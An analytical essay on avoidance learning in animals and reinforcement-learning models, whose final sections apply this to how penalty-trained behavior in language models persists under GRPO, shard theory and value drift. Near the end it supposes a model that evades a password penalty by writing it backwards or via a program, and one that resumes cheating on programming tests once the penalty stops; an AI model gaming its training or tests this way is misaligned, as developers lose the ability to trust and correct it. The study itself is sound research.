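Experimenters can also test whether fear drives avoidance by increasing a rat's fear while it is avoiding. They teach the rat to fear a tone in one box and to avoid shocks in another by crossing to the other side, then play the tone during avoidance. The rat crosses more often, even though the tone was never part of its avoidance training. Psychologists call this effect Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer.

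Campese, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Pavlovian Extinction and Recovery Effects in Aversive Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer*, tested whether the tone keeps this power after extinction. They paired a tone with shock three times, then gave the rats 15 sessions of avoidance training without any warning signal. The next day, some rats heard the one-minute tone 25 times without shock, and froze less and less. In later tests, these rats crossed about 2.8 times a minute during the tone, compared with 4.4 for rats that had not gone through extinction. The effect of extinction lasted at least a week, and two new shocks at the start of the test did not reverse it.

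The timing of extinction mattered. In a separate experiment, Campese and colleagues extinguished the tone before avoidance training, and it later increased avoidance as much as a tone they had never extinguished. The fear had evidently returned during 15 sessions with many shocks. They suggest that time and new shocks together can bring fear back, even though neither was enough alone.

These rats had as many training sessions as the good avoiders in the lesion experiment, on almost the same task. After that much training, rats could avoid without an intact lateral, basal or central nucleus, but a frightening tone could still make them avoid more. Fear can therefore strengthen a practiced response that no longer requires it.

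Campese and colleagues also report that rats crossed equally often before the tone whether or not they had been through extinction, and take this as a sign that avoidance in general was unaffected. That comparison is weak because each rat heard the tone only after slowing to two crossings a minute, which would have made the groups look alike before the tone anyway. Extinction also took place in a different box, so the rats may still have feared the avoidance box.

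The tone's effect on avoidance depends on the amygdala, but in a different way from avoidance itself. Campese, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Lesions of lateral or central amygdala abolish aversive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in rats*, found that damage to the lateral or central nucleus eliminated the effect. Kim, Farb and colleagues (2022), in *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, also found that the central nucleus was necessary. The central nucleus can therefore contribute both to freezing, which prevents avoidance, and to the increase in avoidance that a frightening tone produces. McCue, LeDoux and Cain (2014), in *Medial Amygdala Lesions Selectively Block Aversive Pavlovian–Instrumental Transfer in Rats*, found that the medial nucleus is also necessary for the tone to increase avoidance, although rats can avoid without it.

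### Longer training can make fear harder to extinguish

Martínez-Rivera, Sánchez-Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, found that rats were harder to calm after longer training, the opposite of what we would expect if fear simply faded with practice. They trained 78 male rats on much the same platform task as Bravo-Rivera and colleagues, with nine tones a day. One group trained for 8 days and the other for 20.

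At the end of training, both groups spent about 89 percent of the tone on the platform and froze for about 35 percent of it, so the extra 12 days had not reduced freezing. The experimenters then blocked the platform with a clear barrier and played 15 harmless tones a day for four days. Both groups froze equally at first, but freezing declined much less in the overtrained rats, and the tone continued to suppress their lever pressing. When the experimenters removed the barrier, 75 percent of the overtrained rats spent at least 70 percent of the tone on the platform, compared with 37 percent of the other group.

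Martínez-Rivera and colleagues think that losing the platform made the overtrained rats more anxious. If so, these rats should have frozen more as soon as the barrier went in, but they did not. The rats' shock history suggests another explanation. Both groups had received about 20 shocks in total, because the rats rarely failed to avoid the shock once they had learned how. The 8-day group had been shocked on about one tone in four and the overtrained 20-day group on about one in nine, with very few of those shocks in the later weeks. The overtrained rats were therefore used to long runs of harmless tones, so another such run was weak evidence that the danger had passed. If this is right, longer extinction should have helped, and ten days of it instead of four did prevent the effects of overtraining.

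The overtrained rats were more afraid during extinction and more likely to avoid afterwards, so fear may have caused the avoidance. On the test itself, however, the groups froze equally, at about 25 percent, but differed greatly in how much they used the platform. Two further tests with the most persistent rats gave conflicting evidence on whether their avoidance was automatic. When the experimenters put the barrier in another corner, where it blocked nothing, the overtrained rats' time on the platform fell from 89 to 29 percent, presumably because they had learned that the barrier meant no shocks. An automatic response to the tone should have changed less. But when the experimenters removed both barrier and platform, five overtrained rats still spent 85 percent of the tone in the corner where the platform had been, either out of habit or perhaps because they thought the corner was safe.

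### Dopamine and the expectation of safety

If fear does not drive a practiced response, the prospect of safety may, as Oleson and Cheer propose. They draw on Oleson, Gentry and colleagues (2012), whose *Subsecond Dopamine Release in the Nucleus Accumbens Predicts Conditioned Punishment* reported a rise in dopamine at the warning light before successful avoidance. In Oleson and Cheer's account, the light at first lowers dopamine and makes the rat hesitate because it predicts shock, while reaching safety raises dopamine from the start. As the rat succeeds more often, the light becomes the earliest sign of safety, so the rise shifts to the light and encourages the rat to act.

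The account treats safety as a kind of reward. Kutlu, Tat and colleagues provide some support for this in *Dopamine release at the time of a predicted aversive outcome*, where the absence of a shock triggered dopamine release in mice. *Phasic dopamine release in the rat nucleus accumbens predicts approach and avoidance* (Gentry, Lee and Roesch, 2016) also linked dopamine release at a cue to how well rats avoided.

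Other recordings fit this interpretation less well. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction*, dopamine tracked neither the value of an unpleasant event nor the difference between what happened and what the animal had predicted. Oleson's rats were also heading for the lever on successful trials, so the rise in dopamine at the light might reflect preparation to move as much as an expectation of safety. A rat could also expect to reach safety while still being afraid of the light.

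Experiments that remove dopamine are easier to interpret, because they show what the animal needs. Drugs that block dopamine disrupt avoidance but mostly leave escape from a shock intact, so the animals can still move and find the shock aversive. Oleson and Cheer also describe work by Martin Darvas and colleagues, who restored dopamine to chosen brain areas in animals that otherwise lacked it. The animals needed dopamine in both the amygdala and the striatum to learn avoidance, but only in the striatum to keep avoiding once they had learned.

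## A reinforcement-learning model of avoidance without fear

If animals need dopamine in the amygdala to learn avoidance but not to keep avoiding, they may use one process to learn about danger and another to produce the response. A model from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and computer programs learn by trial and error from reward and punishment, has a similar division. It shows how fear could create an avoidance response that later continues without fear, and its arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

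### The actor and the critic

*Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* describes the model's two parts, a critic and an actor, in its own simulations of rats. The critic learns how good or bad each situation is, and the actor learns by trial and error which response to choose. The paper connects this design with two-factor theory, which also has two learning processes, and with Seligman and Johnston's expectancy theory, in which animals choose responses based on the outcomes they expect.

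In a shuttle box, the critic's job is to predict what will follow the warning signal. Call this prediction V, on a scale where a shock is −1 and no shock is 0. A negative V stands for fear. Each trial produces a prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward or punishment, V(next) is the value of the situation that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later events less weight. The same error then changes both parts of the model:

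V(now) changes by αδ

preference for the chosen action changes by βδ

The numbers α and β set how fast the critic and the actor learn. (Developers train language models with updates related to the actor's.) Finally, a formula called softmax turns the actor's preferences into probabilities:

P(jump) = e^(preference for jumping) / [e^(preference for jumping) + e^(preference for staying)]

Equal preferences make a jump 50 percent likely, and a lead of 3 for jumping makes it about 95 percent likely.

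Much of the actor-critic model is Mowrer's theory in mathematical form. The signal comes to evoke fear, and when a jump ends the trial safely, the fall in fear is a positive prediction error that strengthens jumping. But V does not appear in the softmax formula, so fear affects what the actor learns and has no direct effect on what it does. In Hull's formula, fear multiplies learned strength, so an animal without fear does not respond.

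### Five shocks and ten jumps

Suppose α is 0.2, β is 1, and V and both preferences start at 0. Every trial ends in a situation worth 0, so γV(next) is always 0. For the first five trials, the gate is shut, and the dog stays where it is and gets a shock.

The first shock produces an error of −1. V falls to −0.2 and the preference for staying falls to −1. The critic now predicts part of the second shock, so the error is only −0.8, which brings V to −0.36 and the preference to −1.8. After five shocks, V is −0.672 and the preference for staying is −3.36.

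Then the gate opens and the dog jumps. No shock comes, so r is 0 and the error is 0 − (−0.672), or +0.672. Getting no shock is better than the critic predicted, and this is the model's answer to the old puzzle of how a shock that never happens can reward a jump. V recovers by a fifth of the error, to −0.538, and the preference for jumping rises to 0.67. Each further jump removes a fifth of the remaining fear and adds a little less to the preference than the one before.

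| | V | Preference for staying | Preference for jumping | P(jump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| After 5 shocks | −0.672 | −3.36 | 0 | 0.966 |
| After 1 jump | −0.538 | −3.36 | 0.67 | 0.983 |
| After 10 jumps | −0.072 | −3.36 | 3.00 | 0.998 |
| After very many jumps | 0 | −3.36 | 3.36 | 0.999 |

After ten jumps, fear is about a tenth of its peak and the dog almost always jumps. Fear fades while jumping persists because the negative errors from the shocks and the positive errors from jumping both update V, where they cancel. The actor adds the negative errors to the preference for staying and the positive errors to the preference for jumping, so they don't cancel there. With these settings, V is always one-fifth of the sum of the two preferences, and that sum can return to 0 while the gap between them keeps growing.

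The result resembles what Mineka and Gino found in rats, whose fear declined with extended training while their avoidance stayed strong. It also removes a difficulty in Solomon and Wynne's idea of anxiety conservation, which could not explain what rewards a jump made too fast for fear to develop. In the actor-critic model, the jump can continue without reward because the preference for it stays the same once prediction errors stop.

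The model also fits Fernando and colleagues' rats, whose lever pressing did not reflect the safety signal's new value until pressing produced the signal again. An actor would behave the same way, since its preference for pressing can change only through a new error. But the model does not fit the moderately trained males in Sears and colleagues' experiment. Their avoidance collapsed in a test where they never heard the devalued tone, so they must have taken its new meaning into account before an error could change their behavior.

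Starr and Mineka's yoked rats are also a problem for the model. The critic's prediction of danger should fall as much in these rats as in the learners, but the yoked rats lost their fear only when an extra cue marked the end of danger. This suggests that the model should give safety its own value. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* describes a computational model in which a signal associated with safety appears to reward avoidance. The simulations reproduced the finding that leaving out the signal sped up extinction in female rats but not in males.

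Giving safety a positive value would also help the model explain why dopamine rises at the warning light. In the worked example, V can rise no higher than 0, so the light never predicts anything good. Oleson and Cheer, however, think that dopamine rises at the light because the rat comes to expect success, and they cite other work showing that a cue can switch between good and bad meanings over repeated pairings. If reaching safety were worth +0.5, V could become positive and the light would predict something good. This assumes that dopamine carries the same kind of error for avoided harm as for reward, but *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* calls dopamine's role in learning about unpleasant events controversial.

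### Shutting the gate again

Suppose that after the ten jumps the experimenter turns off the shock and shuts the gate, so the dog has to stay. The critic was predicting only −0.072, so the error is +0.072 on the first blocked trial and shrinks on each later one. Even an endless run of blocked trials would raise the preference for staying by just 0.36, from −3.36 to −3.00. The chance of a jump when the gate reopened would fall from 99.83 to 99.75 percent.

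This assumes that being held in place updates the actor as if it had chosen to stay. Otherwise, the actor learns even less from blocked trials.

The prediction conflicts with experiments in which response prevention sped up extinction, including those with Solomon's dogs behind the glass barrier. The model also fails to explain why people's fear returned when the experimenters took away their button, because V depends only on the signal and not on which responses are possible.

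Blocking the jump would work much better straight after the five shocks, when V is still −0.672. Enough harmless trials would then bring the preference for staying back to 0, and the dog would be equally likely to stay or jump. The model therefore predicts that response prevention works best on animals that are still afraid. Martínez-Rivera and colleagues found that avoidance returned more often in overtrained rats, as this prediction might lead one to expect, but those rats were no calmer than the others when the blocked trials began. Having too little fear left to learn from therefore probably doesn't explain why their avoidance was so persistent.

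The model better accounts for the rats that climbed back onto the platform after their fear had met the criterion for extinction. It treats fear and preference separately, so fear can fade while the preference remains. But only six of the 22 rats climbed back, whereas an actor with preferences like those in the table would have returned almost all of them to the platform.

### A small cost for jumping

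Jumping and staying both give r = 0 in this example, so an actor that never stops jumping does no worse than one that stays. A real jump takes effort, so suppose that r is −0.1 after each jump.

1. The dog has had its five shocks and then jumps many times. V settles at −0.1, because the critic comes to expect the effort. The preference for jumping levels off at 2.86 and the dog jumps on 99.8 percent of trials.
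2. With the shock off, the dog eventually happens to stay. It pays no cost and gets no shock, so the error is 0 − (−0.1), or +0.1. The preference for staying rises by 0.1, and V rises to −0.08.
3. The next jump is now slightly worse than the critic predicted. The error is −0.02, and similar small errors follow until V is back at −0.1. Together they lower the preference for jumping by 0.1.

Each harmless stay therefore narrows the gap between the two preferences by 0.2. The gap starts at 6.22, so the dog becomes as likely to stay as to jump after about 32 stays, and then comes to prefer staying.

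Avoidance can now extinguish, but slowly. The first stay takes about 500 trials on average, and all 32 stays take roughly 2,800. Most of those trials are spent waiting for the first few stays, since each stay makes the next more likely. A long run of blocked trials would reduce the total to about 1,050, so with the cost included, response prevention also has some effect. But the dog would still jump on more than 99 percent of trials just after the gate reopened. This is a poor match for Baum's animals, whose avoidance extinguished rapidly after a few minutes on the grid.

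Extinction would be faster if avoidance took more effort. By contrast, carrying anxiety pills, an example of low-cost avoidance in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, is so easy that leaving them at home would be only slightly better than expected, even if nothing bad happened.

### An action whose value is never retested

Other reinforcement-learning agents store a separate value for each action. These agents can also avoid indefinitely, but for a different reason.

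Let Q(stay) and Q(jump) be the two stored values. After each trial, only the value of the chosen action changes, by α(r − Q), and the agent always chooses the action with the higher value. After five shocks with α at 0.2, Q(stay) is −0.672 and Q(jump) is still 0. The agent then jumps on every trial. After a thousand jumps, Q(stay) is still −0.672, because it can change only when the agent stays.

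A penalty of 0.1 for jumping doesn't stop the agent from jumping, because it lowers Q(jump) only to −0.1, still well above the −0.672 for Q(stay). Blocking the jump has a large effect. Each harmless trial removes a fifth of the error in Q(stay), which reaches −0.09 after nine trials. Staying is now the better action, so the agent no longer jumps when the gate opens. The actor-critic agent would hardly have changed after the same nine trials.

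The stored-value agent keeps jumping because it relies on an old estimate that it never checks. Seligman and Johnston's theory explains persistence in much the same way, but the agent doesn't have to predict a shock or represent why staying is bad. If we define fear by the value of the best available action, the agent is calm when it can jump and afraid when it can't. The volunteers with a button showed the same pattern. The agent also fits Lovibond's finding that people who could keep pressing a button during extinction continued to expect the shock.

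The model has more trouble explaining the six rats on the platform, since removing the platform should have corrected the value of staying off it. The rats may have stored separate values for the box with and without the platform. The agent also has to always choose the action with the higher value. If it tried staying on one trial in 50 to explore, after about 450 trials it would have had the nine harmless ones it needed to stop avoiding.

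### Habits without values

Both of these agents learn from how well things turn out. An older view is that habits form simply because an animal keeps doing the same thing in the same situation. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turned this view into a computational model. Its update rule can be written as:

H(action) changes by α_H × (c − H(action))

H is the strength of the habit in a given situation, and α_H is the speed at which habits form. c is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for every other action. The rule does not include reward or punishment.

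Suppose that α_H is 0.005 and a rat crosses a shuttle box on all 30 trials of each day. After 5 days, or 150 crossings, H is 0.53. After 20 days, or 600 crossings, it is 0.95. This is one way to explain why Sears and colleagues found that devaluing the safety signal stopped avoidance in males after 5 days but not after 20. The actor-critic model has no such explanation, because in the worked example its preferences have almost stopped changing after a few dozen jumps. The same habit rule gives a strength of only 0.15 after 33 trials, which is as much practice as de Wit and colleagues' students had with each signal in the longer training, and those students did not develop habits. (The value of 0.005 is made up to show that a slow process could produce this pattern, and an experimenter would have to estimate the real rate from the animals.)

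A rule that only repeats old actions cannot explain why the rat started crossing. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues pair the habit system, which doesn't calculate values, with a goal-directed system that does. The habit system learns from every action, whichever system produced it, so an action the rat first chose for its results gradually becomes a habit.

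In the simulation, the agent chose between two actions on each trial using a weighted mixture of a goal-directed system and a habit system. Action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did, until the reward probabilities swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system had lost influence as the habit of choosing A grew. After the swap, it soon learned that B was better, and it regained influence when the agent was earning less than that system could have earned. The habit system continued to favor A long after the swap, until the agent had been choosing B fairly consistently.

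In a shuttle box with the shock turned off, unlike in this simulation, jumping still brings no shock. The animal loses only effort by continuing, so little would prompt the goal-directed system to take over again. Each jump also strengthens the habit, which could last indefinitely without fear or any belief that staying is dangerous.

The abstract of *Habits without values* reports that the model reproduces several known features of habit, such as insensitivity to devaluation and the tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of the result, which shows that repetition alone could produce them. Miller and colleagues also compare the brain areas used in model-free learning, which relies on past rewards, and model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how the environment works. They point out that the two kinds of learning mostly use the same areas, and that these overlap more with the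 areas for goal-directed action than with those for habit. This counts against the view, held by many researchers, that habits are model-free and goal-directed actions are model-based, because one would then expect model-free learning to overlap more with habit.

A two-system account also fits Sears and colleagues' finding that suppressing the dorsolateral striatum reduced overtrained rats' avoidance only when the tone had come to signal shock. Klein and colleagues' finding that overtrained rats no longer needed the lateral amygdala for avoidance is weaker support, because habit is only one possible explanation of the change.

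The habit rule doesn't include fear, so it can't explain why a frightening tone made practiced rats cross more often in the experiments by Campese and colleagues. The actor-critic model can't explain this either. Both would need an added mechanism by which fear drives a response the animal has already learned.

### A warning signal with several moments

The worked example treats the warning signal as a single situation, but the signal lasts for several seconds and becomes more dangerous as the shock gets closer. *A Temporal Difference Account of Avoidance Learning* (Michael Moutoussis and colleagues, 2008) presents a model that includes this change over time. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes the model again and applies it to therapy.

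State 1 is the moment the light comes on. If the animal stays where it is, it moves through States 2 to 5 and then to State 6, where it is shocked. At first the animal cannot jump. The shock in State 6 makes State 5 aversive, State 5 makes State 4 aversive, and so on back to the light. Later, the animal can jump at any point to one of a series of safe states on the other side, with a small penalty for jumping.

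When jumping becomes possible, the animal learns to jump straight from State 1. The light then becomes less frightening because it leads to safety. But the later states stay almost as aversive as before, because the animal now rarely reaches them. Solomon and Wynne similarly proposed that quick jumping conserves fear, but in this model the fear survives only in those later states.

The model also explains why fear returns when the experimenter blocks the response. Suppose an early moment of the signal is worth −0.1 (the penalty for jumping), a late moment is still worth −0.67, and γ is 1. When an animal is forced to stay from the early moment to the late one, the error is −0.67 + 0.1, or −0.57, so the early moment becomes frightening again although no shock has come. The same error occurs when an animal occasionally stays too long by accident at first, and it makes the animal more likely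 to jump early next time.

Blocked trials without shock change this. If each one removes a fifth of the late moment's aversive value, that value is about −0.09 after nine trials. Once the early moment has settled back to −0.1, a slip produces a slightly positive error, and from then on every slip weakens avoidance. Moutoussis and colleagues also found in their simulation that response prevention only had to remove enough of the aversive value for the agent to go on learning by itself, after which avoidance declined gradually. This agrees with the early response-prevention studies, in which rats stopped avoiding sooner than usual but never immediately.

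The model also matches an experiment with rodents that had received unavoidable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then made avoidance possible and turned off the shock at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner, although there was no longer anything to avoid. They kept avoiding for many more trials, but after 270 trials they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. In the model, avoidance fades because the animal sometimes jumps a little late and reaches State 3, where nothing bad happens. State 3 then becomes less aversive, so the animal visits it more often and jumps later and later until it stops jumping.

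If well-trained rats' remaining fear is limited to the later part of the signal, they should press for food almost normally when the sound starts and slow down as it continues. This prediction should be easy to test with Kamin's method, but a single suppression ratio for the whole sound would hide the change.

Moutoussis and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of their model that avoidance in psychiatric disorders does not seem to fade in this way. They also argue that avoidance can delay learning that a situation is safe, but cannot explain how an unfounded fear grows in the first place. People do not avoid perfectly, and each time they enter the situation and nothing bad happens, they should become a little more confident that it is safe. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a café is safe for her, and that if it isn't, people will mock her on 80 percent of visits.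 By Bayes' rule, one visit without mockery should raise her estimate that it is safe to 36 percent, a second to 74 percent and a third to 93 percent.

Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that some anxious people count a harmless visit as a near miss. A gambler who needs a six and rolls a five may feel close to winning, and someone who was anxious in a café may similarly conclude that something terrible almost happened. The visit would then strengthen the fear instead of weakening it. To test this hypothesis, they propose adapting a slot-machine experiment so that healthy and anxious people sometimes narrowly escape a large loss, and comparing their reactions with those to a clearly safe result.

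## Which signals produce penalty-trained behavior in AI systems, and when they disappear

Like the actor in the actor-critic model, a language model in training learns from the results of its outputs. The model answers a prompt, and the developer's software scores the answer. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Penalty-trained behavior is a tendency to do or not do something because the alternative got a low score in training.

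The thing that might disappear for a dog is fairly clearly either the shock or the dog's fear, but several things could count as the signal in an AI system, and most of them always disappear.

### What could count as the signal

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop revealing passwords. The penalty is a number, such as −1 for any answer that contains a password. People can't score millions of answers, so the developer may train a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate each answer. Some training methods also use a critic to predict how well the model will score. The advantage is how much better or worse an answer scored than a baseline, which sets the direction and size of the update. The model itself may also contain a representation of harm, a pattern of internal activity that occurs when a request or an answer is harmful.

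| Signal | Nearest counterpart in a shuttle box | In the released model? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Shock | No |
| Reward model | Shock generator | No |
| Critic | Learned fear of the warning signal | No |
| Advantage | Prediction error | No |
| Representation of harm | Fear, if it drives the behavior | Possibly |

Developers usually freeze a model's weights before they release it. Frozen weights cannot change, so it is no surprise if the model still withholds passwords when no penalty, reward model, critic or advantage is present, just as a dog that had lost the ability to learn would keep jumping.

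Persistence of the behavior is more informative if the developer trains the model further without the penalty, because the weights can then change and the behavior could fade, as in extinction.

A researcher can also test the model when its representation of harm is missing, either because a disguised request failed to evoke it or because the researcher removed it, much as experimenters damaged the amygdala in trained rats. If the model still withheld the password, its behavior would not depend on that representation. As with the rats, the researcher would have to check that no other part of the system served the same function. The comparison doesn't require the model to feel anything.

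### Eight answers to one prompt

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model gives several answers to the same prompt, and the software compares their scores:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call GRPO a leading method for training on problems whose answers a program can check. GRPO saves memory by not using a critic. A model trained this way can therefore learn to withhold something even though the training software has no counterpart of learned fear.

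Suppose the model gives eight answers. Two reveal a password and score −1, and the other six score 0. The average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each penalized answer gets an advantage of about −1.73, and each of the others gets about +0.58. The update makes answers that reveal the password less likely and the others more likely.

The size of the penalty makes no difference here. If it were −100, the average and the standard deviation would also be 100 times larger, so the advantages would be the same. In dogs, by contrast, avoidance lasted longer after stronger shocks. Penalty size does matter if the answers also differ in other scores, or if the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in the version that *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) analyzes.

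Once the model has learned to withhold the password, all eight answers score 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0, so the advantage formula gives 0 divided by 0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting every advantage to zero when this happens. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the update then has no effect on the weights. If the developer also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, only that penalty remains in the update.

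As the penalized answer becomes rarer, a group of eight answers is more likely to contain none. If the model reveals the password with probability p, the chance that none of the eight answers reveals it is (1 − p)^8. That is about 10 percent when p is 25 percent, 92 percent when p is 1 percent, and over 99 percent when p is 0.1 percent.

Groups with identical scores are common. In *EP-GRPO* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues trained a model on math problems with eight answers per group. The scores were identical in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (59 percent), and the proportion rose from 54 percent early in training to 62 percent late. He and colleagues found that 28 to 45 percent of batches gave no usable signal. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that use software tools. The math results include groups in which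 every answer was wrong, so they show how often the signal vanishes, not how often a model has mastered a task or a prohibition.

### Turning the penalty off

Suppose the developer removes the penalty for revealing passwords. If the model never reveals one, every answer still scores 0. The update is the same with or without the penalty, much as Solomon's dogs had the same experience whether or not the shock generator was running.

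A dog that stays put by accident gets no shock, and can learn from this that staying is safe. A model trained with GRPO can't learn from a harmless slip in this way, because GRPO stores no prediction of a penalty for the slip to correct. If the model reveals a password after the penalty has been removed, that answer scores 0 like the other seven, so every advantage is still zero.

Withholding will therefore fade under GRPO only if something favors the withheld answer or otherwise changes the weights. Suppose one of the eight answers reveals the password and now scores 0.01 because that makes it slightly more useful, while the other seven still score 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, even this small benefit gives the revealing answer an advantage of +2.65, and the others get −0.38.

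In the actor-critic example, by contrast, a small penalty for jumping took about 2,800 trials to end avoidance. The language model might need fewer updates once it started revealing the password, but it would have to reveal it first. About one group in 125 would contain such an answer if p were 0.1 percent, and about one in 125,000 if p were one in a million. The benefit would also matter much less if the answers differed in other ways that affected their scores.

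Developers can also keep updating a model when all its answers are good. A method from He and colleagues does this by adding made-up scores to the comparison. Suppose a harmless answer scores 1 and an answer that reveals a password scores 0. If slightly more than half of the groups in a batch have identical scores, the method might add six scores spread between 0 and 1 to a group of eight harmless answers. Each real answer would then be above average, with an advantage of about +0.73.

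The model would keep being pushed toward the kinds of answers it already gives, somewhat as a rat may get a safety signal after every successful crossing. This might make withholding last longer, but He and colleagues didn't test whether their method preserved a prohibition. They tested whether it improved accuracy, mainly in math.

### The shard-theory argument

Zero advantages can explain why a disposition stays the same, but not what the model has become disposed to do. It might withhold passwords because it has learned to treat them as private, or because it expects a low score for revealing them. *Shard Theory* gives an overview of a research program that tries to explain how the rewards a system gets in training shape its values. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who started the program, argue that reward need not become the thing the system seeks. Their argument has several steps:

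1. Reward comes after the system has acted. The update strengthens the computations that led to the action, so they are more likely to occur again in similar situations.
2. The update can strengthen only computations that took place. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot has been processing information about the trash and the can, not about the button.
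3. The robot therefore learns to put trash away when it sees trash. It does not automatically learn to seek presses of the button.
4. Over time, many rewards produce many dispositions like this, each active in situations similar to those that formed it. Turner and Pope call these dispositions shards.
5. A system that acts on these dispositions doesn't have to expect a reward in order to act.

The same applies to penalties. A model may withhold a password because the request evokes a disposition to withhold it. If so, there is no reason to expect its behavior to change when the scoring is turned off.

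The first step describes methods such as GRPO reasonably well, although an update changes a huge number of weights, not just those behind a single computation. The second step is harder to defend for language models. Before developers start rewarding a model, they train it to predict large amounts of text, some of which discusses AI training. The model could therefore already represent the idea that someone will score its answer, and the update could strengthen behavior based on that idea.

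Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this when he made the argument in 2022. He now thinks that training on human ratings may well reinforce thoughts about reward, and that experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Broad training may also weaken the argument. A robot that only collects trash can get every reward by caring about trash. For a system that also writes poems and solves equations, fewer goals would lead to high scores on every task, and one of them is to get a high score. Critics of shard theory therefore expect broad training to favor systems that pursue reward more directly.

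A model that withholds passwords only because it expects a penalty might stop withholding them once it had evidence that nobody was scoring it, like a volunteer who knows that the shock generator is unplugged. A model disposed to protect private information would not have that reason to stop. While the penalty is on, both models might behave identically.

Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, doubts that training would produce the intended value. Responding to Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds, he expected the system to pursue something else that had merely accompanied diamonds in training. A penalty for revealing passwords could go wrong in a similar way. If the software penalized only exact copies of a password, the model might learn to write it backwards, and that habit could last indefinitely without protecting the password.

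### Whether prohibitions last less well than positive values

Turner has also argued that training an AI not to harm people is more fragile than training it to help them. He contrasts a prohibition on killing with a baby's liking for juice.

The baby first learns to drink juice that is in front of it. Later it happens to turn around, sees some juice and drinks it, so the reward also strengthens turning around. It can then learn to cross a room for juice in the same way. Each new step leads to a situation in which the baby already knows how to get a reward, so the disposition spreads and becomes more sophisticated.

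Turner thinks a prohibition on killing lacks this property. Refraining from killing may bring a small benefit if the system expected a penalty, but it does not lead to further situations where refraining is rewarded again. The prohibition therefore stays simple while the system's other goals develop. Those goals may eventually lead the system to choose plans that cause a death too subtly to trigger the prohibition.

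This argument is more about bypassing a prohibition than about the prohibition fading. A model might keep refusing to state a password but still write a program that prints it. If the developer never penalized such programs, training may not have extended the prohibition to them.

Turner presents the argument as an intuitive guess and offers no experiment to support it. One objection is that learning depends on whether the system's choices affect its reward, not on whether it is pursuing a goal or obeying a prohibition. Someone who always has juice doesn't need to get better at finding it, and someone in a desert without juice has no reward to learn from. Similarly, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong.

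In GRPO, a penalty and a missing reward also produce the same updates. If the six harmless answers score 1 and the two that reveal passwords score 0, the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73, the same as with scores of 0 and −1. Any difference in how long the two dispositions last would therefore have to come from what the model learns to do.

Some prohibitions also require a lot of activity. Never eating moldy food may mean checking the fridge, throwing things out and buying fresh ingredients. A system can get better at each of these steps, much as the baby gets better at finding juice. Turner's argument therefore applies best to prohibitions that a system can satisfy by doing almost anything other than the prohibited act.

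### How later training could erode the behavior

Unlike the actor, which has a separate number for jumping, a language model has no separate number for withholding passwords. The same weights help produce many behaviors, so training the model to write better code could also change how it handles passwords, even when every advantage on password prompts is zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that each update on other tasks raises the odds of revealing a password by 1 percent. The probability would rise from 0.1 percent to 10 percent after about 470 updates. By then, if the penalty were still on, more than half of the groups of eight answers would contain a penalized one, and GRPO would push the probability back down. Without the penalty, this correction would not occur. Real changes could go in the other direction or largely cancel out.

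A penalty for drifting from a reference model could either erode the behavior or preserve it. The reference model is often a copy that the developer saved before the current stage of training. If that copy revealed the password in 25 percent of its answers, the penalty would pull the model back toward 25 percent. Yu and colleagues point out that when all the scores in a group are identical, only this pull guides the update. But if the developer saved the copy after the model had learned to withhold passwords, the pull would help preserve the behavior. Neither effect would occur in the training run by He and colleagues, who set the drift penalty to zero, which they describe as standard practice.

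Developers may also later reward behavior that conflicts with the earlier prohibition. A company might first train a model to keep passwords private, then reward it for solving customers' login problems as quickly as possible. Shard theory itself allows for this, and Turner uses the term "value drift" for cases where new rewards substantially change the balance between a system's dispositions. A disposition could therefore outlast the reward that formed it but be outweighed by others when the system gets a different reward.

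### Performing an action and withholding one

Solomon's dogs had to jump a barrier, whereas a model that withholds a password has to avoid giving a particular answer. This is closer to passive avoidance, as when a rat stops running down an alley after being shocked there. The difference is a serious problem for the analogy, because punished behavior often recovers when the punishment stops, especially if the behavior still brings a reward.

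A hungry rat has a reason to try the alley again if there might be food at the end, and a strong incentive to keep running if it finds food and gets no shock. A dog has less incentive to stay still, because that saves only the effort of a jump.

A penalized answer is often more like running for food, because the model learned it through reward. For example, a model may have learned to cheat on a programming test because cheating earned a high score, and a developer then added a penalty. If the penalty ends but cheating still earns the high score, successful cheating will get a positive advantage as soon as the model tries it in a group where the honest answers fail. The long persistence of active avoidance in dogs is therefore a poor reason to expect the model to remain honest.

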